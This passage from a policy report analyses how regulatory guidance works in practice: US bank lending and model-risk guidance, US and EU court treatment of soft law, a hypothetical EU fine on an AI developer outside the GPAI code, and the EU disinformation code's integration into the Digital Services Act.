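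GAO agreed that the guidance was a policy statement and did not create a "binding norm", but concluded that it was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) explains that the Act adopts a very broad definition of "rule", which covers any general agency statement designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The Act's sponsors had said in Congress that they meant to include such statements. GAO therefore did not need to decide whether banks felt free to ignore the guidance, and it accepted that the text did not determine the outcome of any examination. Its reasoning would apply equally to a policy statement that every bank ignored, so the decision does not prove that the agencies had made binding law, although it is sometimes cited as proof of that.

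The agencies responded to the wider complaint about guidance in a joint statement in September 2018, and in 2021 they turned its principles into binding regulations. Under these regulations, supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners may not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still cite guidance as an example of safe practice and criticise practices they consider unsafe or unsound. The change may make little difference to a bank in practice, because an examiner who can no longer properly write that it made "exceptions" to the 2013 guidance can still write that its loans to heavily indebted companies were unsafe and cite the guidance as an illustration.

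On 5 December 2025 the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance and the 2014 questions and answers. They called the documents "overly restrictive", said the documents had pushed lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter", and cited the failure to submit the guidance to Congress. They replaced them with eight general principles without numerical limits. A bank now defines "leveraged loan" for itself and considers whether the borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period". The agencies also promised to seek public comment on any further guidance, as they had done for the 2013 guidance.

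The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC in withdrawing the guidance, and had taken no action to rescind its own version when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* appeared shortly after the announcement. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) calls it an open question whether the remaining version has any legal effect. Its legal effect matters less to banks than how the Federal Reserve's examiners use it.

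Examiners will still review how banks make leveraged loans and rate their risk after the guidance's withdrawal, using general principles of safe lending, according to the OCC's bulletin *Leveraged Lending* (2025). Banks are free of the six-times figure, but they know less about what an examiner will object to.

### The guidance on models

Banks use statistical models to score borrowers, price assets, detect fraud and estimate losses, and a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on this risk, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

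Under the guidance, banks should keep an inventory of their models, document how each one works and use it only for purposes it suits. People who did not build a model should validate it by checking that its design is sound, monitoring whether it keeps working as conditions change, and comparing its predictions with outcomes. The central idea is "effective challenge", or critical review by people with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed.

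SR 11-7 became the standard well beyond the banks it addressed. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied on it heavily. According to RiskTemplate (2026), financial technology companies, insurers and asset managers also wrote their policies around it because it was the most concrete document available. RiskTemplate is a vendor's blog and gives no figures, so this is thin evidence of how far the practice spread. But it suggests that firms outside bank supervision had more reason to follow SR 11-7 than the loan guidance. The loan guidance limited profitable lending, which outside firms readily took up. SR 11-7 gave them a procedure they would otherwise have had to invent, which was a reason to adopt it even though no bank examiner would check.

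The agencies kept the core text for fifteen years, adding to it instead of rewriting it, according to the history in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC adopted it in 2017 with minor changes, the OCC added a booklet on it to its examiners' handbook, and in 2021 the agencies issued a statement on models that detect money laundering. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that the guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to" require them to validate their models every year, probably because some banks or examiners had been treating annual validation as compulsory.

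Machine learning spread through banking during those years. The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly enough to cover it, but validation became harder because reviewers can't easily judge the design of a system when its builders can't fully explain its results. Banks had to work out for themselves how to apply the guidance to these systems.

The three agencies replaced the model guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version defines a model more narrowly, excluding simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", a much stronger disclaimer than any in the 2013 loan guidance. Even so, banks may keep most of the validation procedures they built for the old version.

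The new guidance does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or other content, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies say this is because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other kinds of AI remain covered. A bank therefore has official advice on how to test a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not on how to test an AI agent that does the same job. The agencies avoided publishing advice that could soon be out of date, but they left banks with none on the models they have the least experience checking. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask banks and the public for information on the subject "in the near future".

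## How courts in the US and the EU treat guidance

Bank supervisors withdrew their leveraged lending guidance themselves, but a firm can also ask a court to strike guidance down. Whether that works depends first on when judges will hear the challenge. US courts sometimes hear one before the agency has penalised anyone. EU courts usually don't, but they hold the European Commission quite firmly to what it has published about its own decisions. Guidance also comes up in cases about other matters, where judges have to decide how much weight to give an agency's reading of the law.

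### Getting US guidance struck down

US courts generally review only "final" agency action, which completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Agencies often argue that guidance has no such consequences because it binds nobody. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000).

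The case concerned air pollution permits, which states issue and the EPA can block. A 1992 EPA regulation told states to write "periodic monitoring" into a permit if the underlying emission standard required no regular testing. In September 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that also required states to check whether the testing in existing standards was good enough, and to add more if it wasn't. Power companies and trade associations for the chemical and oil industries sued. They told the court that states were using the guidance to demand continuous smoke monitors from plants whose standards called only for a trained observer to look at the plume.

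The EPA pointed to the last paragraph of the document, which described it as "intended solely as guidance". The judges called this boilerplate that the EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991. Citing Anthony's 1992 article, they looked at the agency's conduct instead. They held that a document is "for all practical purposes" binding if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. The EPA also argued that it might still change the guidance, but the court replied that "all laws are subject to change". By then every state, except perhaps Florida and Texas, was following the guidance.

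The court heard the challenge because the guidance was binding in practice, but the companies won because the EPA had "in effect amended" its 1992 regulation, which it could lawfully do only after public notice and comment. The court set aside the whole document. If the EPA had pressed just as hard for a reading the regulation allowed, the court might have heard the companies' challenge and ruled against them. In earlier cases, though, the same court had decided whether an agency should have taken public comments by asking whether its guidance was binding in practice.

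Later judges have been harder to convince. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the D.C. Circuit refused to review EPA guidance on water pollution from Appalachian coal mines. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that states and mining companies were legally free to ignore the guidance, and that a company could sue if the government refused it a permit. This reasoning puts legal effect ahead of practical effect. It also assumes that a company will risk a refusal in order to sue, which few of the companies Parrillo studied were willing to do.

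### Changing guidance without public comment

For years the D.C. Circuit also limited how agencies could revise guidance. An agency could issue an interpretation of its regulation without seeking public comment, but had to seek comment before changing that interpretation significantly. In a 2006 letter, the Labor Department told lenders that mortgage-loan officers generally had no right to overtime pay. In 2010 it broke the D.C. Circuit's rule by withdrawing the letter and taking the opposite view without seeking comment.

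The lenders' trade association sued, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the Labor Department. According to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the D.C. Circuit had imposed a duty beyond the "maximum procedural requirements" of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency that can issue an interpretation without taking public comments can therefore change it the same way.

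Under US law, agencies thus face few formal obstacles when they update their interpretations. Some of the burden falls on firms that relied on the old version. The Supreme Court pointed out that these firms have some protection, because an agency must give fuller reasons for abandoning a position on which people have heavily relied. Congress has also written safe harbours into some statutes, including the overtime law, for employers who followed the earlier interpretation.

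### How much weight US judges give it

The basic standard comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises in case of fire. The official in charge of the wage law had published a bulletin on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that judges need not follow such a document but should weigh it according to how thorough and well reasoned it is, how consistent it is with the agency's other statements, and whatever else gives it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

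Courts' preference for consistent guidance is a problem for an agency whose subject changes quickly. If the agency rewrites its guidance every year as evidence comes in, a judge may give the latest version less weight than a text left unchanged for a decade. The reduction is probably modest, because judges also consider thoroughness and reasoning, and an agency can show both by explaining what it has learned. But it still gives the agency a legal reason to leave old guidance as it is.

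Judges have sometimes deferred more to an agency when it interprets its own regulation rather than a statute. Under a doctrine called *Auer* deference, they accept the agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation even if they would have read it differently. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, asked the Supreme Court to end the doctrine. The Department of Veterans Affairs had granted him disability benefits from 2006, when he reopened his claim, rather than 1982, when he first applied. The dispute was over what the department's regulation meant by "relevant" service records.

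In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court kept but narrowed the doctrine that judges defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. Before deferring, a judge must try every ordinary method of interpretation and find the regulation still ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its "fair and considered judgment". Judges should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises firms, which again favours guidance that changes slowly.

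Four of the nine justices added that an agency's interpretation "never forms the basis for an enforcement action", because the agency must always rely on the regulation itself. This may give firms little protection in practice, since an agency can still fine a firm for breaking a regulation that the court then interprets exactly as the guidance does.

### What the end of *Chevron* changed

From 1984, the US Supreme Court required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they thought another reading was better. This was called *Chevron* deference, after the case that established it. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

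When *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, little changed for guidance, which had rarely received *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court had already said in *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000) that opinion letters, manuals and similar documents deserved only *Skidmore* weight, and *Loper Bright* left that standard in place. The Court wrote in *Loper Bright* that an agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, and that courts have historically given more respect to interpretations that an agency adopted soon after the statute and then kept.

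Since 2024, however, agencies have had less reason to issue a regulation just to announce how they read an unclear phrase in a statute. Before then, an agency that put its reading through notice and comment could expect judges to defer to it. Now it has to persuade them, whether the reading appears in a regulation or a guidance document. A regulation is still stronger in other ways. It binds firms directly, and if Congress has given the agency discretion to fill in a statute, judges check only that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

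*Loper Bright* also has little bearing on policy statements, which may contain no legal interpretation for a judge to accept or reject. Much of the guidance that worries firms consists of policy statements.

Craig (2025) found that since the ruling, lower courts had struck down new rules almost 84 percent of the time, far more often than other agency actions such as orders in individual cases. Craig cautions that many of these rules would have been vulnerable even without the ruling. The comparison is also weak evidence about guidance, which seldom gets to court. But if rules keep failing at this rate, agencies may put more of their policy into documents that are harder to challenge.

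Appeals courts disagree about what *Skidmore* now requires. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* describes a Ninth Circuit panel that adopted the immigration appeals board's definition of a theft offence without working out the best reading itself. Critics, including the law professor Christopher Walker, asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had skipped the independent analysis that *Loper Bright* demands. The Fourth Circuit followed the panel's approach, while the Fifth Circuit has doubted whether *Skidmore* adds much. The board decides individual cases rather than issuing guidance, but judges apply *Skidmore* to both. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) describe *Skidmore* weight as one factor in the balance, whereas *Chevron* let agencies control the outcome within certain limits. A court that adopts an agency's reading without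 analysis comes close to restoring that control.

The Supreme Court is considering a related case about the official commentary on the guidelines federal judges use to sentence offenders. Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), judges must follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline, but appeals courts have split over whether *Kisor* changed this, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The Justice Department agreed with the defendant, Kendrick Beaird, that *Stinson* no longer sets the standard, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer to defend it, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026) reported.

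At the argument in October 2026, some justices asked whether ending deference to the sentencing commentary would lead thousands of defendants to seek new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. If the Court keeps deference for that reason, the commentary will keep its force partly because courts have relied on it for so long.

### Why EU courts rarely hear a direct challenge

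The usual way to challenge an EU measure is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This action is available only against measures "intended to have binding legal effects", which rules out most guidance. A French banking association tested this limit in a case about guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency.

In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to ordinary customers. The regulation that set up the agency requires banks and national supervisors to "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines, and a supervisor that declines must give its reasons. The French supervisor announced in September 2017 that it would comply and that the guidelines applied to the firms it supervised. Two months later the French Banking Federation asked France's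 highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul that announcement, arguing that the EBA had exceeded its powers. The court also had doubts, because apart from one directive on mortgages, none of the laws that the guidelines cited had any provision on the governance of retail banking products.

In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that nobody could bring an annulment action against the European Banking Authority's guidelines because they were not binding. A national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid, as Agence Europe's *Court interprets scope of European Banking Authority's powers* reported. The Court of Justice upheld them as necessary for the consistent application of EU banking law. Advocate General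 Michal Bobek, who advised the court in the case, had recommended the opposite result, according to the court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-911/19* (2021).

This indirect route can work. Earlier in 2021, in a dispute between a bank customer and the Bulgarian central bank, the Court of Justice declared part of an EBA recommendation invalid. According to *Judicial Review of EU Soft Law* (Hubkova, 2021), this was the first time the court had done so with a non-binding EU act. But the route depends on a national judge being willing to refer the question. The French banks later brought a second case against EBA guidelines, and the Conseil d'État decided it without a referral to the Court of Justice (Quelhas, *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*).

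In *Appalachian Power*, the judges examined how the EPA behaved and what companies believed would happen to them. The Court of Justice leaves out most of this and asks whether a measure is meant to have binding legal effects. Gentile (2021) sees loopholes in that concept. A body that avoids binding language can put considerable pressure on firms without exposing its document to an annulment action.

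### How much weight EU courts give it

Non-binding EU guidance can still affect the outcome of a case. The leading decision is *Grimaldi* (1989). Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian migrant worker in Belgium, had a hand condition that he blamed on years of using a pneumatic drill. Belgium did not list the condition as an occupational disease, so he relied on Commission recommendations from the 1960s that member states compensate workers for such diseases more widely. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially when they help to explain national law or supplement binding EU law.

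This duty is firmer than *Skidmore* because a judge may not ignore the document, though the judge may disagree with it after considering it. The Court of Justice repeated the duty in the Bulgarian case, where the EBA had not addressed its recommendation to the customer. A national judge hearing a private lawsuit against an AI developer might therefore have to consider soft law that the developer never accepted, although the Court of Justice has not yet said whether the duty extends to a code of practice.

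The Commission itself has less freedom to depart from its guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), companies that had run a cartel in heating pipes challenged their fines, which the Commission had calculated under guidelines published in 1998, after the cartel had ended. They argued that they could not have foreseen fines on that scale. The Court of Justice upheld the fines because companies must expect the Commission to raise its penalties from time to time. It also said that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing guidelines. The Commission may not depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment, and a company that relied on them may be able to claim a breach of its legitimate expectations.

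US agencies face a weaker version of this rule, under which a judge may find an unexplained departure from past policy arbitrary. The EU rule gives companies good reason to want guidelines, because they can hold the Commission to them. It also makes it harder for the Commission to apply guidelines flexibly, though the Commission can still replace them for future cases.

Only the body that wrote the guidelines is bound in this way, so a Commission notice did not protect the travel company Expedia from a national authority. The notice said that the Commission regarded agreements between firms with small market shares as too minor to restrict competition appreciably. France's competition authority nevertheless fined Expedia and the state railway SNCF over a joint venture (Little, 2013, *EU Court Narrows Scope of the De Minimis Principle*). Expedia argued that the companies' shares were below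 the notice's thresholds.

The Court of Justice held in 2012 that national authorities could still act against such an agreement if it appreciably restricted competition. The notice gives them guidance but limits only the Commission. Banning's *Notices of the Commission are not binding for national courts* traces this distinction through the case law. After the 2012 judgment, the Commission had to revise the notice, which it did in the summer of 2014. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Competition Law Compliance* (2014) says another judgment that September "drastically altered the legal landscape".

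For AI developers, the equivalent risk lies outside the AI Act. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act, so no national regulator can depart from its guidelines when enforcing the Act against those models. But data protection authorities and copyright courts apply different laws, and following the Commission's AI guidelines would be no defence under those laws.

### If the Commission fined a developer that had not signed

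Suppose a developer declines to sign the GPAI code, writes its own safety framework and sends the AI Office a comparison of the two. After the Office asks several rounds of questions, the Commission fines the developer for failing to manage systemic risk properly, in a decision that cites the code throughout. The developer believes the Commission has treated the code as law.

A developer could do little in court before the Commission fined it. After the FBF ruling, an annulment action against the code or the Commission's guidelines would almost certainly fail because neither has binding legal effects. The banks in that case used an indirect route, challenging a French supervisor's announcement in a French court. An AI developer would normally have no national decision to challenge because the Commission deals with developers itself. The developer might contest a formal request for information,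 since failing to answer one can lead to a fine, but that case would be about whether the Commission was entitled to ask the questions. EU courts also treat preliminary findings as a step towards a decision and won't review them separately.

The fine, by contrast, plainly binds the developer. The developer would have two months from notification to ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, to annul the fine. It could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing would not automatically suspend the fine.

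The developer would then have to show more than that the Commission's decision often refers to the code. The Commission may use the code as evidence of what a capable company can do about risk, especially as most of the developer's competitors have signed it. The developer's strongest argument would be that the Commission treated a departure from the code as sufficient proof of a breach of the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission fine a company for breaching the Act, so the Commission has to prove that the developer's own measures fell short of the Act's requirements. A decision that omitted this step would contain a legal error. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it would be odd if departing from it were conclusive evidence of a breach.

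The developer could also cite the Commission's public statements that the code is voluntary and that companies may comply by other means. Based on the reasoning in *Dansk Rørindustri*, the developer could argue that the Commission departed from this position without adequate reasons, or treated signatories with similar safeguards more leniently. The argument is untested for AI, and the Commission would reply that it accepts other means only if they work.

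If the fault lay in the Commission's guidelines, for example because they interpreted a duty too broadly, the developer could ask the court to disregard them under Article 277 of the treaty. That article lets a party challenge the general measure behind a decision even after the deadline for challenging the measure directly has passed. In the heating pipe litigation, EU judges allowed such a challenge to the Commission's fining guidelines because the guidelines determined how the Commission calculated the fines. The Commission has said that it will base its AI enforcement on its guidelines, which would help the developer show a similar link between the guidelines and the decision. The code is harder to challenge because independent experts wrote it, though the developer might be able to challenge the Commission's approval of it.

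How the Commission drafts its decision would strongly affect a developer's chances of overturning it in court. EU judges check facts and reasoning closely but are reluctant to replace a regulator's complex technical assessment with their own, and whether a safety test is good enough is a very technical question. Careful officials would therefore begin with the Act's wording, assess the developer's measures separately and cite the code only in support. The developer might face action over the same departure from the code, but it would have a much weaker case than if the decision had relied mainly on the code.

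Even a successful challenge might not change much. The judges could cancel or reduce the fine, but the code and guidelines would stay in place, and the Commission could adopt a new decision with better reasoning. The pipe companies waited more than six years from the Commission's decision to the final judgment, and an AI developer would have replaced the model in question long before then.

### Do courts keep guidance soft?

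Court review may keep guidance from becoming binding even if few firms go to court. A court struck down the EPA's entire monitoring guidance because officials had treated it as binding, and lawyers at other agencies could read the judgment. The risk of losing gives officials a reason to consider alternatives seriously and to base their decisions on the statute. On this view, a handful of cases is enough to affect how agencies behave, just as a few tax prosecutions influence the way many people fill in their returns.

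The counterargument is that firms seldom sue a regulator they must deal with for years, so officials have little to fear from the courts. Parrillo's interviews support this, and so does the list of who brought the leading cases. Grimaldi, Kisor and the Bulgarian bank customer were individuals seeking money, with no regulated business to protect. The pipe makers and Expedia had already been fined. Trade associations brought the mortgage and French banking cases and joined the power companies in *Appalachian Power*. An association can sue without any single member having to confront the officials who handle that member's applications. None of the cases began with one company deciding to defy guidance while it still needed the regulator's goodwill.

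Agencies that lose in court may also reword their guidance to satisfy judges without changing how they behave, as the EPA tried to do with its disclaimer. *Appalachian Power* discourages this because the judges looked past the wording, but the EU test gives officials more reason to be careful about their language than about how hard they press for compliance.

The reply is therefore stronger for AI guidance in the EU than for most US guidance. In the US, a trade association can sue early on behalf of companies if it can persuade judges that the agency treats its guidance as binding. In the EU, the FBF ruling would be an obstacle for an association that sued over the Commission's AI guidelines, and there would be no national supervisor's decision to challenge instead. A developer would generally have to depart from the guidance on its own, wait for a fine and then sue the body that will supervise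 its next model.

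## The EU disinformation code: from pledge to audited commitment

The EU has already brought one voluntary code for technology companies into binding law. Its code on online disinformation began in 2018 as a set of promises by platforms and advertisers. Since July 2025 it has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest platforms keep their promises under the code. Shortly before the change, those platforms withdrew almost a third of their promises.

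### The voluntary years

The companies that signed the code in 2018, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, promised to close fake accounts, label political advertising and stop disinformation sites from earning advertising money. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* describes this as the first time the industry had agreed on its own standards against disinformation. But each company largely decided what to report. When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found no common indicators of how well the companies' policies worked. In May 2021 it published guidance on strengthening the code.

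The signatories finished a much longer version in June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Each company chooses which measures to sign up to. The commitments come with questions to answer and figures to supply, as Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains. For the media literacy commitment, for example, a platform reports how many times people saw its educational material. The signatories wrote in the preamble that they wanted the code to become a code of conduct under the DSA, so they knew in 2022 that auditors might later check their promises.

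Twitter left the code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Earlier that year it had been the only major platform to send the Commission an incomplete report, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. The Commission still opened a DSA investigation into the company, now called X, that December. It covered, among other things, whether X was doing enough against manipulated information.

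The companies that stayed often could not show that they had kept their promises. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) checked the first reports under the 2022 code and found that platforms had only partly complied, with some data missing or unreliable. EDMO, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed the first half of 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). It compared the platforms' reports on eight commitments with its own checks and a survey of experts, and found a "clear gap" between the commitments and the verifiable evidence, as Kroet reported. Platforms may have done more than they could document, but outsiders could not verify it.

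The reports still had some uses. According to Democracy Reporting International, they were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to the platforms for data under the DSA and how many the platforms had refused.

### How the DSA uses the code

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" their services pose, including risks to elections and public debate, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks. The Act does not list what a platform must do about disinformation, much of which is lawful speech.

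Under Article 45 of the Act, the Commission must encourage voluntary codes of conduct that could fill such gaps. A code needs clear objectives and performance indicators, and the Commission and a board of national regulators assess whether it has them. The disinformation code's signatories asked for this assessment in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. Both bodies approved the code on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July. EUbusiness' *Brussels integrates disinformation Code into EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) links the July date to the DSA's audit cycle.

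Article 37 of the Act requires each very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Since the code was recognized, the auditor must cover the platform's commitments under the code as well as its duties under the Act. After a critical audit, the platform has a month to report how it has followed the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them.

Keeping to the code can also help a platform show that it is reducing risk. The European Commission says that "full adherence" may count as an appropriate measure (*Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025). It is unclear how much this helps a platform that signed up to less than half of the code.

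Companies that stay out of the code also face some risk. Under recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Commission may invite a platform to take part in a code. If the platform refuses without a proper explanation, the Commission may take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act. The Commission would still have to prove a breach of one of the Act's articles, so the recital doesn't support Democracy Reporting International's description of such a refusal as a potential violation.

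Much of the arrangement therefore remains voluntary. A company may decline to join, choose its measures and withdraw from them later. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but breaking a promise under the code is not itself an offence. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45 lets the Commission and the board "invite" them to take action. But if the Commission finds that a very large platform has breached its special duties under the Act, the platform must draw up an action plan, which may have to include joining a code.

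Signing does not guarantee that a company will be found compliant either. When the Commission recognised a similar code on illegal hate speech in January 2025, it said that taking part "does not in itself presume compliance", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates code of conduct on countering hate speech*.

### The promises companies withdrew

As part of the conversion, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed new lists of the measures they accepted, which the Commission published on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compares these lists with the 2022 ones for eleven services, counting each measure once for every service that accepted it.

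| Part of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Other advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Shared transparency website | 154 | 139 | −10% |
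| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| **Total** | **855** | **586** | **−31%** |

The total understates the change in some ways. Three of the parts (monitoring, the website and the task force) cover how signatories run the code and report on it, and companies mostly kept their promises in those parts. Without them, the number of promises fell 44 percent, from 490 to 273. The total also leaves out Twitter, which had dropped all its promises by leaving the code. On the other hand, it gives a minor reporting measure the same weight as a promise to pay fact-checkers, and it counts a single decision by Meta twice, once for Facebook and once for Instagram.

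Microsoft cut the most, dropping about half or more of its measures on each of LinkedIn, Bing and its advertising service. LinkedIn dropped all its fact-checking measures, saying they were disproportionate to its risks. But in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk from election misinformation and similar problems as "high" and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

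Google Search and YouTube also dropped fact-checking. Google said it already had "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which is the Act's own wording. It is entitled to comply this way, but it did not list its alternative measures in its filing.

Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures, even though Mark Zuckerberg had announced on 7 January that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It said it would keep the measures under review. TikTok made some of its fact-checking promises conditional on similar services doing the same, so if Meta leaves that part of the code, TikTok can drop those promises without violating its commitments.

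Some withdrawals have other explanations. Google's advertising service and TikTok each dropped 24 measures on political advertising because they did not allow it or were about to ban it. Together these make up nearly a fifth of all measures dropped. Google blamed its decision to stop political advertising on a separate EU regulation due to apply from October 2025. Democracy Reporting International replies that platforms still have to enforce a ban, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during Romania's elections.

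All the companies also dropped a promise to fund an independent body that would vet researchers who want platform data. EDMO had already done some of the work to set up the body. The loss may matter less than it appears, because the DSA has its own vetting procedure, for which the Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025.

### Audits and enforcement since July 2025

In March 2026, platforms published their first reports since the conversion, covering the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The first audits of the disinformation commitments fall in the 2025–2026 cycle. Companies had not published all their documents for that cycle by 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), so it is too early to judge how strictly auditors interpret the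 commitments.

Auditors began with the hate speech code, and the results were uneven. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's journal *Compact*, found that five of the code's seven very large signatories included it in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments. Across all DSA duties, the share of auditors' conclusions that were negative fell from 11 percent in the first year to 6 percent in the second. Nineteen platforms still received a negative overall opinion, because failing a single duty is enough to receive one.

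The platforms have a good deal of influence over these audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that they choose and pay the auditor, and that in the first round some of them also defined the benchmarks for their own compliance. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X hired another firm after its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical. FTI has been just as strict with Pornhub, which it rated non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row, and Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors. An audit can record a failure, but the Commission has to act on it.

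As far as is known, no platform has been penalised over its commitments under the disinformation code. The Commission has so far used its powers on other subjects. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, and it later fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal and unsafe goods. On 30 November 2026 it accepted binding promises from Meta on tools for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation decisions.

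The Commission still relied on informal pressure during an emergency in 2026. At the end of July, tens of thousands of people rushed to the Spanish enclave of Ceuta after false online claims that the border was open, and at least 80 died. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, publicly told Meta and TikTok to increase monitoring and work more closely with fact-checkers, according to BSS's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026). Within days, the companies agreed to a new arrangement for alerting fact-checkers in a crisis. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, notes that this arrangement was also voluntary, with the DSA in the background. The code already had a rapid response system, and both companies had kept most of their fact-checking promises, yet officials felt the need to negotiate again.

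### Stronger promises or fewer promises

Supporters of turning the code's pledges into audited commitments argue that fewer promises are worth more if someone checks that companies keep them. Companies had not kept many of the old ones anyway. The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN complains in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms formally abandoned commitments they had ignored for years. If so, the services changed less than the drop in the number of promises suggests.

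Platforms that dropped a measure still have to deal with the risk. In *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Mündges told Tech Policy Press that if Meta replaced fact-checkers in Europe with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, it would have to show that the notes work. The code can also influence companies that never signed it. In November 2026 the Commission proposed new election guidelines for all very large platforms, according to its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*. They draw on practices developed under the code, especially the rapid response system. The guidelines would not be formally binding, but X would have to take them into account.

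Critics say the conversion gives companies a reason to promise less, and the timing supports them, because companies cut their commitments in the same documents they filed for the conversion. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, saying the terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International finds this unconvincing because the code is more specific than the Act, which auditors have to apply anyway. But the code's media literacy measures, unlike the Act, are optional, so a company can avoid being audited on them by withdrawing from them.

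Audits can only be part of the explanation. The same companies accepted the conversion of the hate speech code that January, and so did X. That code mainly concerns already illegal content, so signing it added less to platforms' obligations. Fact-checking had also become politically contentious in the United States, and Zuckerberg's announcement came two weeks before the Commission published the new lists. Most likely, the prospect of audits made companies review their promises one by one, and they then chose which to drop based on politics and cost.

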